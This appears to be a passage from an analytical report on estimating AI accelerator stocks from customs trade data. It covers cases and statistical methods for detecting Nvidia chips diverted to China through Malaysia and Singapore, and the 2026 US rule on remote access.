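Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows why such a check is useful. Epoch first estimated, mainly from the size of Amazon's data centres, that the company had 2.5 million of these chips at the end of 2025. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The bank Morgan Stanley had used packaging capacity to forecast 1.1 million for 2025 alone, which fits the disclosed total well. However, packaging data don't show which country receives the chips, and TSMC packages a chip some time before a server containing it crosses a border.

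### Checks against estimates of computing power

Epoch's sales estimates also allow a test of the formula on real US data. US imports of processing units were worth $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026. With the low, middle and high inputs from the worked example, the formula gives 1.3, 1.9 or 2.7 million GPUs, equivalent to 3.2, 4.8 or 6.9 million H100e.

The comparison figure takes three steps:

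1. The designers that Epoch AI covers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025. The total was probably nearer 13 million, because the world's stock tripled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and reached about 20 million.
2. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, sales in the first half of 2026 were about 10 million to 13 million H100e.
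3. The US received 78% of new computing power in those months, according to Banyan Hill, or about 8 million to 10 million H100e.

The formula's middle result is therefore about 50–60% of the expected figure, and even its high result is too low. Google's TPUs probably explain part of the gap, because they provide far more computing power per dollar than the formula assumes. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 1 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026 and 2 million in the third. The $143.2 billion also leaves out boards and parts under the other two subheadings, and loose GPUs that US factories build into servers.

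The estimate is good enough to show that the US imported millions of H100e in six months, but not to measure a change of 20% or 30% between half-years, because a shift between Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs could change the estimate by that much.

### Published comparisons with customs data

Two published comparisons are at the country level. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents an explorer, introduced in October 2026, that uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. It puts the US share of the computing power supplied since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips China made itself. Banyan Hill adds that China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip had a little over half the world average computing power.

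The explorer is not a fully independent test of the method described here, because its national shares also depend on customs records. Errors in how a country classifies servers or records their origin could affect both estimates.

The other comparison covers all chips. AEI calculated that the US should have net chip imports equal to about 15% of world production, given how many chips it uses and how few it makes. The US recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total. Chips that arrive inside phones, cars and computers could explain much of this gap, as with the GPU line.

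### Accelerators that never cross a border

Customs data can't include accelerators made and installed in the same country, which matters most for China. Companies shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei and the four next-largest Chinese suppliers that IDC named had 47% of the market, so an estimate based on China's imports of finished accelerators would miss nearly half of the new chips.

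It would miss a smaller share of the computing power, because many Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon's main AI chip has about 26% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100.

Imports of chipmaking equipment are a poor guide to the number of chips a country makes, and other sources on domestic production vary widely in quality. Cambricon's annual report lists sales of 117,436 units in 2025, and Epoch estimated that about 110,000 of them were data-centre accelerators. Huawei publishes no comparable figure, and outside estimates of its 2025 accelerator production differ widely: about 805,000 from SemiAnalysis, 700,000 from the research firm Bernstein and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department, whose figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Adding domestic production to an import estimate can therefore introduce a larger error than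 the trade data contain.

Sales of accelerators within a country leave no customs record either. These sales don't change the national total, but they make it harder to know which company or military body has the chips. Chips can also be used remotely from another country. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to China is in other countries, so the hardware appears in those countries' import records.

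### From yearly imports to installed computing power

Trade is a *flow*, the amount that arrives in a period, while installed computing power is a *stock*, the amount that exists at one moment. The two are related as follows:

stock at the end = stock at the start + imports + domestic production − exports − retirements

Annual sales of accelerators can fall while the total stock grows. The world's stock was about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, after about 13 million had been added during the year. If sales had halved to 6.5 million in 2026, the stock would still have grown by about a third before subtracting retired chips.

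Customs authorities do not record when accelerators are retired. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, but its totals do not subtract retired chips. The totals therefore overstate the number still in use, slightly when imports are growing fast and by more after growth slows. If accelerators last four years, and a country imported 100,000 in 2022 and doubled its imports every year through 2026, it would have imported 3.1 million in total, and retiring those from 2022 would remove 3%. If it had imported 400,000 every year, the total would be 2 million, and retirements would remove 20%.

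Idle hardware is harder to account for. Accelerators may sit in a warehouse for months because a data centre lacks power or network equipment. Epoch AI tries to count chips delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are in operation. Amazon's statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed" does not show whether all of them were running.

Customs records can't show how much of an imported server's capacity its owner uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply at about 2.8 million H100e by adding legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access. A companion ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much computing power Chinese AI services need, and reconciled the two estimates with an average utilisation of about 20% across all chips, including those in reserve, in transit or not yet online. At that rate, 2.8 million H100e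 do as much work as 560,000 running at full capacity. Some spare capacity is normal because demand varies during the day.

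## Looking for diverted AI chips in trade data

Diversion means moving goods from the exporter's declared destination to one that export controls forbid. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and most known cases of diversion involve other Asian countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore. Customs data can show that such a country is importing far more AI hardware than before, but they are much less useful for showing whether the hardware stays there.

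### Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Lennart Heim, who researches AI computing power, drew attention to the surge that April. He thought the exports under customs code 8471.80 looked like AI chips and suggested two explanations. Buyers might be hurrying to import before the US AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May, or firms might be processing the goods in Malaysia before shipping them elsewhere. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide.

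Heim was probably right about the goods. The $1.87 billion covers all of heading 8471, including laptops, but Taiwan used to sell Malaysia very few computers. A growth rate that Tom's Hardware later reported implies exports of about $78 million in April 2023. If trade in ordinary computers had stayed at that level, it would have made up 4% of the total for March 2025. The subheading is also consistent with Heim's view, since Taiwan recorded most of its accelerator boards for the US under 8471.80 in 2024. At the 2023 price of an H100 server, $1.87 billion would buy about 55,000 accelerators.

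Published figures for March exports conflict. One is $1.87 billion, while TrendForce relayed a figure of $2.4 billion, up 1,390%. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* gives $3.6 billion for the first quarter and says that exports more than tripled between February and March. January's exports were $1.12 billion, so a March figure of $1.87 billion leaves $0.61 billion for February, which is consistent with that rise. A March figure of $2.4 billion leaves only $0.08 billion for February and implies a 30-fold rise, so $1.87 billion is more likely to be correct.

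### Rival explanations for the surge

Heim gives two explanations, but Malaysian data centres may also have installed the servers, or intermediaries may have sent them on to China. Other records would look different under each of these four explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Malaysian data centres installed the servers | New data-centre capacity and electricity use in line with imports |
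| Firms bought early because of the May deadline | Equipment in storage, and lower imports after May |
| Malaysian factories built servers for lawful export | Malaysian exports of servers that also appear in the buyers' import records |
| Intermediaries sent the hardware to China | Imports that installed servers, stocks and recorded exports can't account for |

Tom's Hardware noted that exports rose sharply in December 2023, shortly after the US tightened its controls on China. This timing doesn't show whether chips were being smuggled, because the controls gave Chinese firms a reason to either smuggle chips or rent computing power in Malaysia, and renting was generally lawful at the time.

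Later evidence supports more than one explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that sales at NationGate, a Malaysian company that assembles Nvidia GPUs into servers, rose 720% in 2024, so some imports were probably boards for local assembly. Taiwan's exports rose again to $2.74 billion in April 2025, as expected if companies were buying early, but data-centre construction could have had the same effect. In May the US announced that it would not enforce the rule. This removed the deadline, so there was no clean test of how much buying the deadline had brought forward.

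There is also evidence of diversion. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia, and a minister said the government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination (Fortune, 2025). The two largest cases in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions total about $4.2 billion over about three years, and some of that hardware may never have passed through Malaysia. Taiwan exported about $10 billion of computers to Malaysia from January 2024 to April 2025 alone. The known cases are therefore too small to account for most of the trade, though undetected diversion could add a lot to them.

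### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. On 5 June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. They found 30 more on 15 October. Associated Press (2026) reported that officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

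The next table compares these shipments with one from a US court case. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. The charges remain allegations. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* gives the details of the shipment.

| Shipment | Servers | Total value | Value per server |
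|---|---|---|---|
| June seizure | 72 | About $13 million | About $180,000 |
| October seizure | 30 | About $12.2 million | About $407,000 |
| Earthmade shipment to Kuala Lumpur | 27 | About $7.6 million | About $281,000 |

All three values are plausible for AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. A server with eight H100s cost about $270,000 in 2023. One with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs sold for about $1 million on China's grey market in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. But the value doesn't identify the hardware. The June units could be older servers with eight GPUs each, for a total of 576 GPUs. They could also be trays from GB300 racks, each with four GPUs and accounting for about $194,000 of the rack's price, for a total of 288 GPUs.

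The smugglers had declared the June shipment as "computer components" and the October shipment as electrical or electronic components (reports differ). The June servers would therefore probably be recorded under 8473.30 instead of 8471.50. The October servers could be recorded under several headings of chapter 85, including the one for chips.

How a server is misdeclared affects which comparisons can detect it. Adding codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 together removes honest disagreements over classification, but it also hides a server falsely declared as a computer part, because the server still counts toward the combined total. A server declared as an electronic component drops out of that total and leaves a gap.

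The misdeclared goods may show up in unit values. Suppose a country exports 500,000 computer parts worth $100 million in a month, or $200 each. Adding 72 servers at their full value of $13 million raises the average to $226. The change is noticeable, but a shipment of expensive graphics cards would look the same. If the exporter also understates the servers' value, the average hardly changes.

The Malaysian shipments may not have entered the country's trade statistics. The paperwork gave Malaysia as a transit point, and countries normally leave goods in transit out of imports and exports. Even if the June shipment had been counted, its $13 million would have been only 0.7% of what Taiwan alone shipped to Malaysia in March 2025. Customs officers found the servers by inspecting the cargo.

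### A correct export record and a rack in Shanghai

Diversion does not always require false descriptions. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a GB300 system with 72 GPUs was in a Shanghai data centre, although the US bans exports of these chips to China. Two Chinese companies had used such racks as collateral for loans. Bloomberg entered a serial number from the case into a public warranty database, which identified Taiwan's Gigabyte as the manufacturer, according to World Journal's *彭博追查Nvidia GB300流入中國*.

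Three days later, Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. The rack was a sample unit, and Gigabyte had obtained the necessary export permits and a written promise not to divert it, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*.

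If Gigabyte's account is right, Taiwan's export record for the rack correctly shows the destination known when the goods left, and later events don't change it. The rack's onward journey would appear in Malaysia's export data and China's import data only if someone declared it there. Even then, an analyst could not tell that the rack leaving Malaysia was the one that had arrived from Taiwan, because trade statistics contain no serial numbers.

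Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, bought 22 Dell servers with Nvidia H800 chips. Bloomberg traced them to a company in Shanghai through documents filed with the Chinese authorities. It then checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with the sale, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

Sometimes the sale itself leaves no export record. The head of Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for around $160 million, according to his plea agreement. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was an ordinary domestic US sale and that the buyer had falsified his identity and paperwork.

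### Mirror gaps and unit values as leads

A gap between two countries' records of the same trade, or a sudden change in unit value, can be a reason to investigate. For example, Malaysia might record $50 million of server exports to Hong Kong in a month when Hong Kong records only $5 million of server imports from Malaysia. Someone may have declared the missing $45 million of servers as another product on arrival, but timing, rules of origin or a disagreement over codes could also explain the gap.

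A jump in unit value can also come from higher memory prices, a switch from trays to whole racks, or a clerk entering the quantity in kilograms instead of units.

Diversion is rare compared with the ordinary causes of mirror gaps, so most alerts are false. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 monthly flows, each for one product code and one pair of countries, and 10 of them include diverted chips. A test for mirror gaps that flags 8 of those 10 and 20% of the other 990 would produce 206 alerts, of which 8, or about 4%, involve diversion.

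A second test raises the share of alerts that are real, but it also causes the analyst to miss more diverted flows. If the analyst keeps only the flows that also show a jump in unit value, and that test flags half of the diverted flows and 10% of the innocent ones, about 24 alerts remain. About 4 of them, or 17%, are real, and the analyst has missed 6 of the 10 diverted flows. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because one innocent cause, such as a new type of server with an unclear code, can trigger both tests.

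Aggregate data have worked better for chips going to Russia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data, which found that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022. The trade showed up in the totals because the exporters had declared these goods as chips for Russia, whereas the smugglers in the Malaysian cases hide the last part of the journey.

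Chinese import data are also becoming harder to interpret because some of the trade is now legal. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Not all of these chips were delivered, but a rise in China's recorded imports of accelerators can now come entirely from legal sales.

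### Records of single shipments

Shipment-level records have one entry for each consignment, often with the names of the exporter and importer and a written description of the goods. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to look for restricted Nvidia GPUs. It found 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

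Aggregate statistics could not have revealed this trade, because $13.4 million over three years is about $370,000 a month, divided among three exporting countries and probably several codes. The shipment records also show that one Hong Kong importer accounted for $8.7 million, or 65% of the total, in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

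Some of the most valuable shipments had suspiciously round values and no recorded weight, freight or insurance. These oddities are useful leads, but they may only mean that someone filled in a form carelessly. Chips also travel to Vietnam for testing, which is a legitimate reason for part of the route.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The method is also biased towards traders who describe their goods truthfully. A search for "H100" would find a shipment labelled as H100s but would have missed all 102 servers that Malaysian customs seized in 2026. Estimating total diversion from shipment records therefore requires another source on how many smugglers use false labels.

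The written descriptions are often too vague to identify the chips. The data firm WireScreen found records of a Chinese reseller shipping chips and servers to Russia. The records did not name the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar.

The best-known use of shipment data concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. According to Thairath, a Thai newspaper, Bloomberg's figure of 136,000 imported GPUs came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Bloomberg compared the records with an inventory by Nvidia, which had catalogued equipment equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

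Some of the 50,000 may have been in storage, in transit or at other sites. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that a US official visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres in 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 the US added the company to a trade blacklist because of the risk of diversion.

Researchers can also use shipment records to check what companies say. Nvidia said it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but import records show that Megaspeed received $787 million of Nvidia hardware after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both can be true, because server makers also sell Nvidia hardware. One of Megaspeed's suppliers is Aivres, a Chinese-owned server maker in California. Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of equipment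 to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Those records don't show that any of it went illegally to China.

Enforcement agencies can see individual US export filings, which are not public, but this access is of limited help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, partly because people can forge the documents, and on-site inspections as high. But inspectors can also be deceived. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case showed inspectors dummy servers instead of the real ones.

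### How researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips

If the customs data were good enough, an analyst could estimate diversion by subtracting a country's exports and installed servers from its imports. Suppose a country imports $10 billion of AI servers in a year, exports $3 billion, and installs $6 billion, give or take 15%, in its data centres. The unexplained remainder is $1 billion, but the uncertainty about installed servers alone is $0.9 billion, so the remainder could be anywhere from $0.1 billion to $1.9 billion, or about 3,000 to 56,000 GPUs at the price of an H100 server.

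Published estimates take a different approach and rely mainly on press reports, court documents and online advertisements.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 | Press reports, online listings |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Grunewald and Fist's estimate, projected to 2025 |
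| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Indictments, press reports, online listings |

Grunewald and Fist wrote their 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In an earlier paper, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, into China that year. The 2025 paper models two routes using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and records the spread of results.

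On the first route, many small sellers bring in chips through shell companies:

chips per year = sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

The simulation assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The range for sellers is centred on about 70, the number the Wall Street Journal found advertising restricted GPUs online and roughly the number in the researchers' own search of three Chinese websites. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from how many chips a typical seller handles, because the highest assumed monthly volume is 59 times the lowest, while the highest number of sellers is only 4 times the lowest.

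In the second route, 1 to 10 cloud companies in Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. The middle of these ranges gives about 63,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist assume a 75% chance that only the first route was in use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

None of these inputs comes from customs statistics. The paper cites customs data on Russia only as a precedent. It also notes that Nvidia's sales to Singapore were 18% of its revenue in 2024, but that figure is based on where customers were billed. IBTimes UK reports that Nvidia switched in November 2025 to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which reassigned $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to China.

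Epoch AI combines two estimates of diverted chips. One follows Grunewald and Fist's method for sellers in China and gives a median of about 700,000 H100e. The other adds up alleged diversions, which total about 282,000 H100e, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach a median of about 530,000. The main uncertainty is the share of diversion that is detected, which Epoch puts at about 25% but which could plausibly be from 10% to 80%.

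Customs data do contribute to the second estimate. The missing Megaspeed GPUs account for about 111,000 H100e, or 39% of the alleged total, and the 111,000 figure depends on the company's import records. Epoch's model allows that none of these GPUs may have reached China.

The agreement between the three medians is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch reused part of the CNAS model. A large error in the assumed sales per seller would affect all three.

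In November 2026, The Information reported that companies linked to Alice Huang, a businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed, had helped move about 240,000 restricted chips worth $7.5 billion to China. Reuters could not verify this. The number would be about half of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 for all chips smuggled through 2025. Mint's account suggests the $7.5 billion includes the $4.6 billion of hardware Megaspeed imported, much of which was in Megaspeed's own data centres when Nvidia catalogued it. The 240,000 may therefore include chips that the companies bought but never sent to China.

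### Chips that Chinese firms use abroad

A Chinese company can use an accelerator without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, gave the example of a customer in Shenzhen remotely using GPUs in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres. Malaysia records the servers as imports, but they don't appear in China's goods statistics because only data cross China's border. The rent may appear in statistics on trade in services, which don't use HS codes or count processors.

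Internal Megaspeed records seen by Reuters show contracts worth $13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware, some of them with a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Dnews' *Θυγατρική της Alibaba συνδέεται με συμφωνίες δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων με τη Megaspeed*. One order is for 440 systems with Blackwell chips at $1.52 billion, or $3.45 million each. That is about the price of a GB300 rack, and 440 such racks would hold about 31,700 GPUs. The records don't show who used the computing power, or that any of the hardware went to China.

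Remote use is therefore an important innocent explanation for import surges in Southeast Asia. If Chinese customers remotely use much of the capacity of data centres in Johor, Malaysia's imports rise steeply after each tightening of controls on China, just as they would if chips were being smuggled through the country. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes remote use.

Until recently, US rules mostly allowed remote access to advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and calls the new policy restricting remote access a significant shift.

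The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or certain other countries. A GB300 GPU has a TPP of at least 40,000, based on its 8-bit speed, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, are enough to reach the limit. Data centres that share work across a network count as one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later begins to serve such customers.

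The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to the four Asian countries. Taiwan's exports to those countries may therefore fall sharply in the data for December 2026. The size of the fall won't show how much of the earlier trade was diversion, because lawful buyers need licences too.

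Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the government publishes totals, analysts could compare them with Taiwan's exports and Malaysia's re-exports, which would make the estimate by subtraction much more precise.
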